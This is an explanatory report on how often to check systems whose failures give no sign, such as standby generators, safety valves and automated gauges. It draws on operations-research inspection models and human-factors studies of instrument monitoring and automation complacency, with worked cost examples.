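# When to check a system whose failures are hidden: inspection models, restless bandits and human checking of automation

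## Hidden failures and the question of how often to check

A hidden failure gives no sign of itself, so people find it only by checking. Equipment that stands idle until an emergency can fail this way, as can automatic systems that run for months without needing anyone. Researchers in two fields have studied how often to check such systems. Operations research, the mathematics of scheduling and allocation, has models of when to inspect a machine. Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, has models of how often a pilot or control-room operator should look at an instrument.

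A standby generator in a hospital basement runs only when the grid goes down. If its starter battery dies, nothing in the building changes. Staff find out when a technician starts the engine for a test or when the generator fails to start during the next outage. Monthly tests shorten the time the hospital spends without a backup, but they use fuel, wear the engine and take up a technician's morning.

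An operator at an automated gauge has the same problem on a shorter time scale. A controller keeps the pressure in a vessel within limits while the operator does other work. If the controller stops correcting the pressure and no alarm sounds, the pressure drifts out of limits, and only someone who looks at the gauge will know. The operator finds the pressure within limits on nearly every check, but each check takes attention from something else.

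In both cases a system fails at a moment nobody observes, and the expected harm grows the longer the failure goes undiscovered. Checking more often reduces this harm, but past some point the extra effort outweighs the harm it prevents.

### What the answer depends on

A check is a single look at the system that reveals, perfectly or imperfectly, whether it has failed. Reliability engineers call this an "inspection", and psychologists who study instrument panels call it a "sample". The check cost, c, is the money spent on one check, or the time or attention it takes from other work. It might be $200 for the generator; for the operator, it is a second or so in which some other instrument goes unwatched.

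The failure rate, λ, also called the hazard rate, is the chance per unit of time that a working system fails. If the rate is constant, the chance that a system survives for a time t is e^(−λt). A generator with a failure rate of 0.1 per year therefore has about a 9.5% chance of having failed after a year without a check. The belief is the probability, given all the evidence so far, that the system has already failed. It rises between checks and returns to zero when a perfect check finds the system working.

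Detection delay is the time between a failure and the check that finds it. If the technician tests on the first of each month and the battery dies on March 10, the delay is 22 days. The loss rate, k, is the cost of an undetected failure per unit of time. Here k is an average, because the dead generator costs nothing while the grid stays up. If the grid goes down twice a year and each outage without backup costs $50,000, k is $100,000 a year, or about $274 a day, so a 22-day delay costs about $6,000 on average.

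Some losses occur at a deadline rather than building up day by day. The detection window, w, is the time after a failure during which a check can still prevent the loss. If the pressure takes forty seconds to climb from normal to the point where a relief valve opens, w is forty seconds, and a check at fifty seconds is too late to prevent the loss.

### The classical rules for looking at instruments

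The psychologist John Senders proposed in 1964 that an observer should look at an instrument 2W times per second, where W is the bandwidth, the highest frequency in the pointer's movement. The rule comes from the sampling theorem, which states that readings 1/(2W) seconds apart are enough to reconstruct the whole signal. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, explain it with a sine wave, which takes at least two readings per cycle to redraw. A pointer with a bandwidth of 0.5 Hz needs a look every second, and one with 0.05 Hz needs a look every ten seconds. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, reprint the rule and estimate how long each look lasts. If the pointer has amplitude A and the observer tolerates a reading error E, a look takes in log₂(A/E) bits and lasts K·log₂(A/E)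 + C seconds, where K is the time per bit and C is the fixed time for moving the eyes. Multiplying this duration by 2W gives the share of the observer's time that the instrument takes up. With 4 bits per look, 0.05 seconds per bit and 0.2 seconds of eye movement, a look lasts 0.4 seconds and the 0.5 Hz pointer uses 40% of the observer's time. A designer can add up these shares to see whether the observer has time for another dial.

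The first measurements fitted the rule well. Senders had five students watch four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and press a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. According to Eisma and colleagues, the glance rate rose with bandwidth with a slope of 2.44, where the rule predicts 2. Later experiments with six dials gave a slope of only 0.61. That fitted line puts the glance rate at about 0.2 per second for the slowest dial (0.03 Hz), more than three times what the rule requires, and about 0.47 per second for the fastest (0.48 Hz), half what it requires.

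The observers were poor monitors only if the rule fits the task, and by 1966 Senders no longer thought that it generally did. Senders and colleagues concede that most real observers do not reconstruct a signal. They "check-read", which means they look to see whether the needle is inside its limits. The early data had matched the rule because all the signals had equal power and equally distant thresholds, so they differed only in bandwidth.

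In check-reading, the time of the next look should depend on the last reading. After a reading Y (measured from the mean), the best forecast for a time τ later is ρY, where ρ is the signal's autocorrelation, which falls from 1 toward 0 as τ grows. The spread around that forecast is σ√(1 − ρ²), where σ is the signal's standard deviation. The observer looks again when ρY + nσ√(1 − ρ²) reaches the limit L, where n reflects the risk of a miss that the observer accepts. Suppose the limit is two standard deviations above the mean, the accepted risk is 1% (n = 2.33), and ρ decays exponentially with a time constant of one minute. The observer can then wait 40 seconds after a reading at the mean, but only 8 seconds after a reading halfway to the limit.

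People do seem to look in roughly this way. When Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 participants and a modern eye tracker, the chance of a look at a dial depended on the angle and speed of its pointer as well as bandwidth. But a start test on a generator shows only whether the engine runs, not how close it is to failing, so after a good result the owner has just the failure rate to go by.

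In the 1966 report, Senders and colleagues also describe an idea that applies to generators better than bandwidth does. An observer who check-reads faces one penalty for looking and another for a value outside the limits. Together these penalties determine a threshold probability, and the observer should look once the chance of trouble exceeds it. However, their formula for the waiting time starts from an accepted risk that the analyst simply chooses.

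In 1970 Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, based the calculation on payoff. Sheridan's supervisor reads the input to a process, sets the controls to suit, and leaves them alone until the next reading. As the process changes, the settings fit it less well. To work out in advance what a new reading would be worth, the supervisor takes each value it might show, finds the best setting for that value, averages the payoffs weighted by the probability of each value, and subtracts the expected payoff of carrying on with the old information. Statisticians call this preposterior analysis, because it concerns what one would conclude from data that have not yet arrived. The supervisor should wait until the expected value of a new reading exceeds its cost.

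Suppose a check for a hidden failure costs $20 and would save $4,000 if the system had failed. The check is worth its cost once the supervisor's belief that the system has failed passes 20/4,000, or 0.5%. With a failure rate of one per 1,000 hours, that takes about five hours. A rule to check as soon as the belief passes a fixed value is called a threshold policy. The calculation assumes the supervisor must check now or never, but in practice they could also check a little later, and allowing for that can change the answer a good deal.

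In a task of this type, Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, had participants predict a randomly fluctuating signal and decide how long to wait between samples. The score combined a penalty for sampling with the squared error of the predictions. Participants tended not to choose long intervals even when the optimal strategy called for them, so by this measure they checked too often.

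### Why checking needs a standard

The more familiar worry is that people check automation too little, which psychologists call complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments. Under its working definition, a complacent person monitors an automated system at a frequency "lower than some standard or optimal value", with an observable effect on performance. The definition depends on having such a value, because without one an experimenter can count how often someone checks but has no grounds for calling the count low.

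Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not by itself show that the operator's monitoring was deficient. They wrote that to claim behavior is complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when poor system design may be at fault. The passage appears in *Complacency*, an article on the term by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance.

Even an operator with perfect discipline can miss most failures. Suppose other work limits the operator to one look at the gauge every thirty seconds, and the detection window is ten seconds. The failure comes at a random point between two looks, so a look falls inside the window one time in three, and the operator misses the other two failures. Crowded panels add a further problem, which Senders and colleagues describe as a queue. The observer can attend to only one instrument at a time, so a second one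 that needs a look has to wait, and there is always some chance that an event on it passes unseen.

Participants in the study by Eisma and colleagues also came closer to Senders's rule when the fast dials were in the middle of the panel than when they were at its outer edges. Someone who seems to monitor one panel poorly may therefore do better on another, which gives some support to Moray and Inagaki's suspicion of the design.

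One could also use the habits of experienced operators as the standard. In an early study of aircraft landings, Paul Fitts and colleagues recorded where 40 pilots looked and used the number of fixations on an instrument as a measure of its importance. Moray later suggested that the pilots may have looked at some instruments often because their pointers moved fast. Eisma and colleagues point out that this can no longer be checked because Fitts's team did not record the pointers. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency occurs in experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. A standard based on expert habits might therefore reproduce experts' complacency.

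They also find that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. This makes a low rate of checking harder to judge, because an operator who looks at the gauge less often may be making better use of that attention on the manual tasks. The definition needs a normative benchmark, which is a calculated standard of how often a person ought to check, to compare with how often they do. Bagheri and Jamieson built one for a flight simulation in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention.

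### What makes a benchmark sharp

A calculation of this kind can settle an argument about a particular operator only if the benchmark is sharp, meaning that it meets three criteria.

An answer to the question of how often to check must give a number, such as one test every six weeks or one look every twelve seconds. "Monitor closely" and "check in proportion to the risk" do not meet this requirement. A threshold on the estimated probability that the system has failed is also acceptable, provided that someone can convert it into a time to check.

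An optimal checking rate has to be calculated from quantities that can be measured without reference to the behavior being judged. The cost of checking a generator is on an invoice. Its failure rate can be estimated from maintenance records, though perhaps not very precisely: if ten generators produce five failures in five years, the best estimate is 0.1 failures per generator per year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.23. The value of a second of an operator's attention is even harder to measure. If an analyst infers it from the operator's behavior, almost any rate of checking comes out as optimal for some value. Sheridan and Rouse ran a similar backward calculation, looking for the parameters of the input under which each participant's behavior would have been nearest to optimal. This is a good way to diagnose what a person has misjudged, but a poor standard for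 judging their behavior, because nearly everyone would meet it.

Finally, the benchmark has to separate good monitors from bad ones. A precise number is not enough, because departing from it may raise the total cost only slightly. If checking half as often as the benchmark requires raises that cost by 2%, an operator who does so has done little wrong, and a few days of records would hardly distinguish the shortfall from luck. The benchmark should also expose both too little checking and too much. Sheridan and Rouse's participants sampled too often, and counting the failures they missed would not have revealed it.

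## A standby generator checked on a schedule

Most later work on hidden failures builds on a model that Richard Barlow, Larry Hunter and Frank Proschan published in 1963. They took a single unit, such as a standby generator, and looked for the check times that minimize the total expected cost.

The unit starts out working and fails at a random time. The owner fixes the check times in advance. Each check costs c, takes no time, is always accurate and does not affect the unit. The owner loses k per unit of time from the failure until the next check, which finds the failure and ends the process. Chipoyera (2017) goes through the results that the three authors proved under these assumptions in *Inspection and Replacement Models for Reliability and Maintenance*.

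Real generators do not quite fit these assumptions. Starting a diesel engine wears it a little, and an engine that passes a short test may still fail under load. But the assumptions keep the mathematics simple enough to show how c, k and λ combine.

### Equal intervals for a constant failure rate

If the failure rate λ is constant, a generator that passes a check is as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one. The owner faces the same problem each time it passes, so the best schedule has equal intervals of some length T.

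Each check finds a failure with probability p = 1 − e^(−λT), given that the last one found the generator working. The number of checks needed is like the number of coin tosses up to the first head, and averages 1/p. The failure therefore comes to light after T/p hours on average. It happens after 1/λ hours on average, and the difference between the two is the mean detection delay. The expected cost is c for each check plus k for each hour of delay:

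C(T) = c/p + k(T/p − 1/λ) = (c + kT)/(1 − e^(−λT)) − k/λ

To find the best T, set the derivative to zero, which gives k(1 − e^(−λT)) = λ(c + kT)e^(−λT). Multiplying both sides by e^(λT) and dividing by k leaves the exact condition:

e^(λT) − 1 − λT = λc/k

No formula in elementary functions solves this for T, but an approximation does nearly as well. When λT is small, e^(λT) is close to 1 + λT + (λT)²/2, so the left side is close to (λT)²/2, and

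T ≈ √(2c/(λk))

This is the square-root rule. The textbook chapter *Inspection Policies* notes that it has the same form as the classical rule for how often a shop should reorder stock, with the cost of an order in place of c and the cost of holding goods in place of k. In both problems, acting more often means paying a fixed cost more often but reduces the cost that builds up between actions.

A worn generator at a factory with an unreliable power supply might fail on average once in 1,000 hours (λ = 0.001 per hour). If a check costs $10 and an undetected failure costs $50 an hour, the rule gives an interval between checks of √(20/0.05) = 20 hours, and the exact condition gives 19.9. The expected costs until one failure is discovered are as follows.

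| Interval (hours) | Expected number of checks | Cost of checks | Mean detection delay (hours) | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200.5 | $2,005 | 2.5 | $125 | $2,130 |
| 10 | 100.5 | $1,005 | 5.0 | $250 | $1,255 |
| 20 | 50.5 | $505 | 10.0 | $502 | $1,007 |
| 40 | 25.5 | $255 | 20.1 | $1,007 | $1,262 |
| 80 | 13.0 | $130 | 40.5 | $2,027 | $2,157 |

At the best interval, checks cost the owner almost as much as delays in finding failures, so a large gap between the two costs means the owner is checking at the wrong rate.

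The schedule is also a threshold policy, because it calls for a check when the belief that the generator has failed reaches 1 − e^(−0.02), or about 2%. That happens 20 hours after a check finds it working. Waiting another hour then costs an average of 2% of $50, or $1, which is about the hourly cost of the whole schedule. Waiting an hour costs less than this before the 20-hour point and more after it, so 20 hours is the time to check. This calculation compares checking now with checking slightly later, whereas Sheridan's compares checking now with never checking.

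### What a wrong interval costs

The table shows that the interval need not be very accurate. Checking every 10 hours or every 40 hours costs about 25% more than checking every 20. A simpler expression for the cost per hour explains why. The owner pays c every T hours. Failures occur at rate λ and each stays hidden for about half an interval, so the cost per hour is roughly

c/T + λkT/2

At the best interval, both terms equal √(cλk/2). Using r times the best interval divides the first term by r and multiplies the second by r, so the cost rate becomes (r + 1/r)/2 times the minimum. An interval 20% too long raises the cost rate by 1.7%, one half or twice the best length raises it by 25%, and one ten times the best length raises it to about five times the minimum.

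Mistakes about the failure rate matter even less, because λ appears under a square root. An owner who believes λ is four times its true value checks twice as often as necessary and pays 25% more. An error of a factor of two raises the cost by 6%, and a factor of ten raises it by 74%. The same figures hold for mistakes about c or k.

Each check of the hospital generator from the opening example costs $200. The generator's failure rate is 0.1 per year, and a failure costs $100,000 for each year it goes undetected. The rule gives an interval of 0.2 years, or 73 days, at a total cost of $2,000 a year. Monthly tests cost about $2,800 a year. Five years of records from ten generators narrowed the failure rate only to between about 0.03 and 0.23 per year. That estimate is still good enough to set a schedule, because if the true rate lies at either end of the range, testing every 73 days costs less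 than 20% more than testing at the best interval for that rate.

The loss rate is harder to estimate. Monthly testing would be the best policy if an outage without backup cost $288,000 instead of $50,000, and a hospital might well argue that its outages cost that much. The owner has to estimate k from the consequences of outages rather than from current practice.

Rodrigues Dias (2006), in *New Approximate Solutions per Unit of Time for Periodically Checked Systems*, tested how sensitive the cost is to the checking interval for lifetimes with rising, falling and constant failure rates. In one case, an approximate interval was 13.6% longer than the exact one, but the cost rose by only 0.6%. Such a small increase helps an owner setting a schedule, but it also makes it harder to fault a person who checks somewhat too seldom.

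### Other ways to count the cost

The 1963 model ends when one failure is discovered. An owner who repairs the generator and returns it to standby will care about the cost per unit of time over many failures, and Rodrigues Dias shows that the best interval is then longer. An hour of delay still costs k, but it postpones the next round of checks and failures by an hour. In the factory example the difference is about 1%, because a $10 check costs little compared with the $50,000 that a dead generator would lose over an average lifetime. When a check costs a tenth of that loss, the best interval is 29% longer.

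Expensive repairs can also change the best schedule. If a replacement costs $10,000, the factory's best interval rises from 20 hours to 22.5, according to the equations in *Inspection Policies*. If a check and a replacement together cost more than the $50,000 lifetime loss, the owner does best never to check, because leaving a dead unit in place is cheaper.

If the cost of a failure can't be estimated, the owner can instead maximize availability, the share of time the generator is able to run. *Inspection Policies* shows that the same solution applies, with c replaced by the duration of a check and k set to 1. Suppose each test puts the hospital generator out of service for an hour. With a failure rate of 0.1 per year, testing every 419 hours, or about two and a half weeks, maximizes availability. This calculation requires only the duration of a test and the failure rate, but it ignores the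 cost of the technician's time.

A constant loss rate k only averages over times with and without grid power. *Optimum Inspection Policies for a Standby Unit* (Nakagawa, 1980) models the outages directly. They occur at random, six times a year on average, and the owner pays a penalty if the generator is dead or under repair when one starts. A check costs $3, and a repair costs $30 and takes 24 hours on average. For penalties between $150 and $350 and mean generator lives between 1,200 and 4,000 hours, the best interval between checks ranges from 224 to 914 hours.

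With a mean life of 2,000 hours and a penalty of $250, Nakagawa's best interval is 369 hours if each check also makes the generator as good as new, and 399 hours if a check only reveals its condition. The square-root rule, with the penalty spread evenly over the 1,460 hours between outages, gives 265 hours. The rule leaves out two features of Nakagawa's model that favour longer intervals. The owner pays for a repair if a check finds a failure, but not if the outage comes first, because the model ends at the outage. Nakagawa also assumed that early failures are rare.

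Nakagawa also gives a rule for owners who would rather limit the risk than put a price on it. They choose an acceptable probability ε that the generator is dead when an outage begins, then use the longest interval that keeps the probability at or below ε. With a constant failure rate λ, quick repairs and a check every T hours, the generator is dead for roughly a fraction λT/2 of the time, so the longest acceptable interval is about 2ε/λ. For a mean life of 2,000 hours and an ε of 1%, the owner must check every 40 hours. An interval of 399 hours would leave a chance of about 9% that the generator is dead when needed. Few hospitals would accept that risk, even though a penalty of $250 makes it acceptable in the cost calculation.

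### A generator that wears out

Many machines become more likely to fail as they age. Let F(t) be the probability that the unit has failed by age t, f(t) the corresponding density, and T₁, T₂, T₃, … the check times. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan found the condition for the best check times by differentiating the expected cost with respect to each one.

The same condition comes from moving check i slightly later, by a time d. Failures since the previous check, which have probability F(Tᵢ) − F(Tᵢ₋₁), now stay hidden for d longer. Against this, a failure that happens during d itself, with probability f(Tᵢ)d, comes to light at once. Without the move it would have stayed hidden until the next check, so the owner saves k(Tᵢ₊₁ − Tᵢ) in losses and the cost c of that next check. At the best time the extra cost and the saving balance, and solving for the next interval gives

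Tᵢ₊₁ − Tᵢ = [F(Tᵢ) − F(Tᵢ₋₁)]/f(Tᵢ) − c/k

Each interval thus follows from the one before, once the owner has chosen T₁.

*Inspection Policies* works through an example with a Weibull distribution, a standard family of lifetimes in reliability engineering. The failure rate rises in proportion to age, the mean life is 443 hours, and a check costs as much as ten hours of undetected failure. The first check comes after 206 hours and the second 102 hours later. The next intervals are 85, 75 and 69 hours, and by the fourteenth check the interval is down to 47. The intervals shrink because the failure rate rises with age, so after each good check the belief that the unit has failed takes less time to reach the level that justifies another check.

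Barlow and his colleagues proved that the best intervals between checks never lengthen if, for every fixed d, the ratio f(t + d)/f(t) falls as t increases. Lifetimes that meet this condition have a rising failure rate. When the failure rate is constant, the ratio is constant too, and the intervals are equal.

An owner who ignores ageing and checks at equal intervals does not lose much. With the mean life of 443 hours in place of 1/λ, the square-root rule gives an interval of 94 hours. Checking at that interval costs about 11% more per failure than checking at the exact times. Chipoyera similarly concludes that, for units that run for a fixed period and have Weibull lifetimes, spacing the checks evenly need not seriously reduce the profit.

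The exact schedule is also awkward to compute. The owner must guess the first check time, T₁, then calculate the later times from it to see whether the guess was right. If T₁ is too early, the intervals between checks eventually become negative, and if it is too late, they start to lengthen. In the Weibull example, the correct first check is at 205.6 hours. Starting at 200 hours makes the intervals shrink too fast, reaching zero at about the fourteenth check and then turning negative. Starting at 210 hours makes them grow from about the ninth check onward.

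The formula has this instability because an error in one interval causes a larger error in the next. If an interval is an hour too long, the probability of a failure within it is too high, which, in an ageing unit, makes the next interval more than an hour too long. That interval also starts an hour late. The owner has to adjust T₁ until the later times are sensible, and each further check in the schedule requires T₁ to more decimal places.

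This was a serious obstacle when computing was expensive, so several researchers looked for shortcuts. In *Inspection policies* (1988), Kaio and Osaki compared three of them with the exact method.

Joseph Keller's shortcut, from *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* (1974), replaces the separate check times with a density n(t), the number of checks per unit of time at age t. If checks are frequent, the interval near age t is about 1/n(t), and a failure there stays hidden for half of that. While the unit survives, the expected cost per unit of time is

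c·n(t) + kλ(t)/(2n(t))

where λ(t) is the failure rate at age t. The first term rises with n(t) and the second falls, and their sum is smallest at

n(t) = √(kλ(t)/(2c))

This applies the square-root rule at every age, so when the failure rate has risen fourfold, the owner should check twice as often. To turn the density into a schedule, the owner adds it up from age zero and checks each time the total reaches a whole number. The method needs no guess at T₁ and works for any lifetime distribution. It is least accurate at the start of the Weibull example, where the failure rate climbs from zero and the density changes a lot within one interval. Keller's method puts the first check at 178 hours instead of the exact 206, but the fourteenth at 1,033 hours, close to the exact 1,026.

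In 1972, A. G. Munford and A. K. Shahani proposed checking whenever the probability of a failure since the last good check reaches a fixed value p, chosen to minimise expected cost. This makes the schedule a threshold policy for ageing units too. It is not exactly optimal, because the best threshold changes somewhat with age. In the Weibull example, the best fixed value is 21.5%, which puts the first check at 246 hours.

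Toshio Nakagawa and Kazumi Yasui kept the exact formula but applied it backward. They picked a check time late in the unit's life, assumed a small difference between the last two intervals, and calculated the earlier times from there. Errors shrink as the calculation moves to earlier times.

Kaio and Osaki ran the comparison for a system with a mean lifetime of 200 time units and a rising failure rate. A check cost 20 and an undetected failure cost 1 per time unit.

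| Method | First check | Expected cost | Extra cost over exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (Barlow, Hunter and Proschan) | 122.9 | 95.11 | – |
| Backward calculation (Nakagawa and Yasui) | 126.2 | 95.13 | 0.03% |
| Fixed probability (Munford and Shahani) | 130.7 | 95.39 | 0.3% |
| Check density (Keller, as developed by Kaio and Osaki) | 113.9 | 95.54 | 0.5% |

The methods' first checks differ by up to 17 time units, but their costs differ by less than half a percent. Kaio and Osaki concluded that the differences do not matter and that owners should use the most convenient method, which they thought was the density method. Their figures also show the instability of the exact method. Two runs whose first checks are only 0.05 time units apart differ by 65 time units at the fourteenth check. Their expected costs differ by just 0.1%, because few units survive long enough for the late checks to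 matter.

*Two optimization models of the optimum inspection problem* presented two more ways to compute the inspection times as recently as 2005. Chipoyera argues that modern computers have removed most of the difficulty. For an owner, the shape of the failure rate is now a bigger source of error than the method of calculation.

### An unknown failure rate

All of these schedules require a lifetime distribution, and the owner of a new type of generator may not have one. A cautious owner can choose the schedule with the lowest worst-case expected cost, called a minimax schedule. Cyrus Derman worked one out in 1961 for an entirely unknown lifetime distribution (recounted in Roeloffs, 1963, *Minimax surveillance schedules with partial information*).

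A minimax schedule needs an end date, because checks on a unit that never fails would otherwise cost an unlimited amount. Suppose the factory needs its generator for 1,000 hours. The worst moment for a failure is just after a check, since the failure then stays hidden for a whole interval. A failure just after check i costs the owner the price of i + 1 checks plus k times the next interval. If this cost were higher after one check than after the others, the owner could reduce the worst case by shortening that interval and lengthening the rest. So in the minimax schedule all these costs are equal. A failure one interval later adds the cost of one more check, so each interval must be c/k shorter than the one before.

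With c at $10 and k at $50 an hour, c/k is 12 minutes. The best plan has 100 checks, with intervals that shrink from 19.9 hours to six minutes. The owner never pays more than $1,005, regardless of whether or when the generator fails. The intervals shrink because the owner has already spent a lot on checks by the time of a late failure, which leaves little room for further losses. This result doesn't depend on assuming that the generator ages.

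That plan guards against failures that always happen at the worst moment between checks. A generator's failures aren't timed this way, so it is more reasonable to expect them, on average, halfway between two checks. Keller's density uses that assumption, and *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* includes a minimax solution. In the factory example, the density gives a first interval of about 28 hours, and the intervals shrink toward zero at the end. The expected cost is $707 for every lifetime distribution.

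How well the minimax schedule does depends on the true failure rate. An owner who knew that λ was constant at 0.001 per hour would pay about $630 over the same 1,000 hours, so not knowing it adds 12% to the cost. If the rate were 0.0001, an owner who knew it would check every 63 hours and pay about $300, less than half what the minimax schedule would cost. The schedule therefore suits a unit that lasts about as long as the job, but is needlessly expensive for a very reliable one.

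A little information about the lifetime distribution helps. Roeloffs assumed that the owner knows one percentile of it, such as the age by which 10% of units fail. Kander and Raviv (1974), in *Maintenance when Failure Distribution of Equipment is Only Partially Known*, added the assumption that the failure rate rises with age, which rules out many of the worst cases. Beichelt (1981), in *Minimax inspection strategies for single unit systems*, considered both units that the owner replaces after a failure and units that the owner doesn't.

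Planning for the worst moment does make sense when the failure would be a person's. Viscolani (1992), in *Random inspection schedules with non-decreasing intensity*, gives the example of a taxpayer who stops declaring income and would start again just before an inspection if its date were known. The inspector should then check at random. If checks arrive at random at a constant average rate, the mean delay is a whole average interval instead of half of one, because a failure is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. With the factory's figures, the best average interval drops to 14 hours and the cost rises by 41%, an increase that an owner has no reason to accept for a machine. *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* treats the case of a fixed number of checks as a game between the inspector and the person inspected, and the inspector's best strategy is again random.

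An owner who expects to run generators for years can instead learn the failure rate from the checks. Iyer and Vecchia (*Journal of Quality Technology*, 1990) studied an automated production process that can malfunction without anyone noticing. They derived the interval between checks that costs least when the failure probability is known, and then a procedure that estimates the probability and the best interval together as the results come in. The procedure worked well in their simulations.

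The owner can start with a guess at λ and check at the interval the square-root rule gives. If a share p of the checks at interval T find a failure, the estimated rate is −ln(1 − p)/T, which is close to p/T when p is small. The owner puts this estimate back into the rule and repeats the process. About ten failures are enough to estimate the rate to within a factor of about two, which keeps the extra cost below about 7%. Checking more often does little to speed this up, because the number of failures depends on the hours the generators spend on standby. Adding generators of the same type helps far more.

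Ten failures can take a long time to collect, and until then the owner learns mostly from checks that find the generator working. Suppose the owner's first estimate is 0.001 failures per hour, weighted the same as a record of one failure in 1,000 hours. The first interval is 20 hours. If the generator then stands by for 3,000 hours without failing, the record becomes one failure in 4,000 hours, and the interval doubles to 40 hours. The checks move further apart because the good results lower the estimated failure rate. If the unit is known to wear out, the checks move closer together as it ages, even with the same good results. The owner of a single generator cannot easily tell whether its failure rate rises with age, and has to rely on the records of older units of the same type.

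## A safety device whose test can be wrong

The generator schedules assume that every check gives the right answer and leaves the machine as it was. Neither assumption may hold when testing a safety device. An isolation valve in a pipeline stays open for years, and operators shut it only if a pipe breaks. To test it, a technician closes the valve, measures how much still flows through, and reopens it. The measurement may be wrong, and the technician may leave the valve in worse condition.

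### Intervals set by a risk limit

A dead valve does harm only when an emergency calls on it. Engineers call such an emergency a demand, and they judge a protective device by the chance that it is dead when a demand comes. If the device worked at its last test, the chance that it has failed by a time t later is 1 − e^(−λt), or about λt when λt is small. This chance climbs steadily from zero to λT just before the next test, so its average over the interval is half the final value:

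average unavailability ≈ λT/2

Golay (2005), in *Risk-Informed Operational Decision Management (RIODM)*, describes a device that has a failure rate of 0.0001 per hour and is tested every 1,000 hours. It is dead 5% of the time, so if it is needed at a random moment, there is a 5% chance it won't work.

Safety standards limit this chance. Green (2016), in *Proof Testing*, lists four "safety integrity levels" for devices that rarely have to act. The average probability of failure must be below 10% for level 1, 1% for level 2, 0.1% for level 3 and 0.01% for level 4. Engineers set the level by how much protection the hazard requires, then decide how often to test. Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* quotes the clause of IEC 61511, the standard for the process industry, that ties test frequency to this probability. The calculation does not include cost. The longest acceptable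 interval is 2ε/λ, where ε is the limit, as in Nakagawa's rule.

*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses an illustrative valve with a failure rate of 0.016 per year. The valve gets a full test only when the plant shuts down, every four years. Its average unavailability is 3.2%, which is good enough for level 1. To reach level 2, the operators would have to test it at least every 15 months.

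Maintenance engineers also use a version of the rule that starts from how often a company will accept an accident. *An Integrated Risk-Informed Multicriteria Approach for Determining Optimal Inspection Periods* (Mateus, Assis and colleagues, 2025) quotes it as T = 2 × M(device) × M(demand) / M(accident), where T is the interval between tests and each M is the mean time between device failures, demands or accidents. HSE's valve fails once in 62.5 years on average. If a demand comes every ten years and the company accepts one accident in 1,000 years, the interval is again 15 months.

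Using a risk limit removes the need to estimate the loss rate k. As a benchmark, though, the limit can show that testing is too rare but not that it is too frequent, because weekly tests meet any limit that yearly tests meet. An error in the assumed failure rate also matters more under a risk limit than under the square-root rule. If a device fails four times as often as the engineer assumed, it is dead four times as often as the limit allows.

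Operators can check the assumed failure rate against experience. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, gives the example of a plant with 500 smoke detectors, each assumed to fail at a rate of once per million hours. The operators should expect to find about four failures a year, whether they test the detectors once or four times a year. If they keep finding many more, the assumed rate is too low.

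### Tests that miss failures

Suppose each test has a probability β of missing an existing failure, independently of earlier tests. The first test comes half an interval after the failure on average, and each miss adds a whole interval. The mean number of misses is β/(1 − β), so the mean detection delay is

T/2 + Tβ/(1 − β) = (T/2) × (1 + β)/(1 − β)

With a perfect test, a failure stays hidden for half a test interval on average. That rises to 0.61 intervals if the test misses 10% of failures, 1.5 if it misses half, and 9.5 if it misses 90%. If operators test HSE's valve every year, it is unavailable 0.8% of the time with perfect tests and 2.4% with tests that miss half of all failures. With the weaker tests, they would have to test every five months to get unavailability back below 1%.

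More frequent tests help only if each one has a new chance of finding the failure, and many tests miss the same failures every time. In HSE's example, operators can move the valve part of the way every three months without shutting down the plant. This reveals a stuck valve, but not one that fails to close completely. Failures that the partial test can find account for 0.009 of the yearly failure rate of 0.016, and the rest stay hidden until the four-yearly shutdown. Quarterly partial tests cut the unavailability from 3.2% to 1.5%, but even hourly ones could not cut it below 1.4%. To reach level 2, the operators would also need a full test about every two and a half years.

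Some failures are hard to test for. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* gives the example of explosion-suppressing powder canisters, which a test would destroy. SINTEF notes that a test with a real gas leak or fire would itself be a hazard.

A good result is also weaker evidence when the test can miss failures. The factory owner tests the generator when the belief that it has failed reaches 2%, which happens 20 hours after a perfect test. If the test misses half of all failures, a good result lowers the belief only to about 1%, and it climbs back to 2% in 10 hours. The best time for the next test therefore depends on the earlier tests as well as the last one. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* (Parmigiani, 1996) uses dynamic programming to find the exact optimal schedule for tests that can err and take time, for any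 lifetime distribution. Dynamic programming finds the best action now by working out the value of the situations it could lead to. The method still requires a search over starting conditions, much like the search for the first check time in the 1963 model.

### False alarms

A test can also condemn a working device. Let α be the probability of such a false alarm and r the cost of the replacement that follows. If the device does not age, the replacement is no better than the device it replaces, so false alarms simply add αr to the average cost of a test. With misses included, the cost per unit of time is roughly

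(c + αr)/T + (λkT/2) × (1 + β)/(1 − β)

and the best interval is

T = √[2(c + αr)/(λk) × (1 − β)/(1 + β)]

Misses shorten the interval and false alarms lengthen it. Cavalcante, Scarf and Berrade (2019), in *Imperfect inspection of a system with unrevealed failure*, suggest costs for an isolation valve in a utility network. A test costs $100 and a replacement $2,000. The valve faces a demand once in ten years, and a failure to close then costs $100,000, so k is $10,000 a year. With a constant failure rate of 0.1 per year, the formula gives these results:

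| Test | Best interval (months) | Mean detection delay (months) | Yearly cost of tests, false alarms and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 5.4 | 2.7 | $447 |
| Misses half of failures | 3.1 | 4.6 | $775 |
| 10% false alarms | 9.3 | 4.6 | $775 |
| Both errors | 5.4 | 8.0 | $1,342 |

A false-alarm rate of 10% raises the cost here as much as a miss rate of 50%, because each false alarm costs as much as 20 tests. With both errors, the best interval is the same as for a perfect test, but the cost is three times as high. If a $500 second check could show whether each alarm was real, false alarms would add $50 to the average cost of a test instead of $200.

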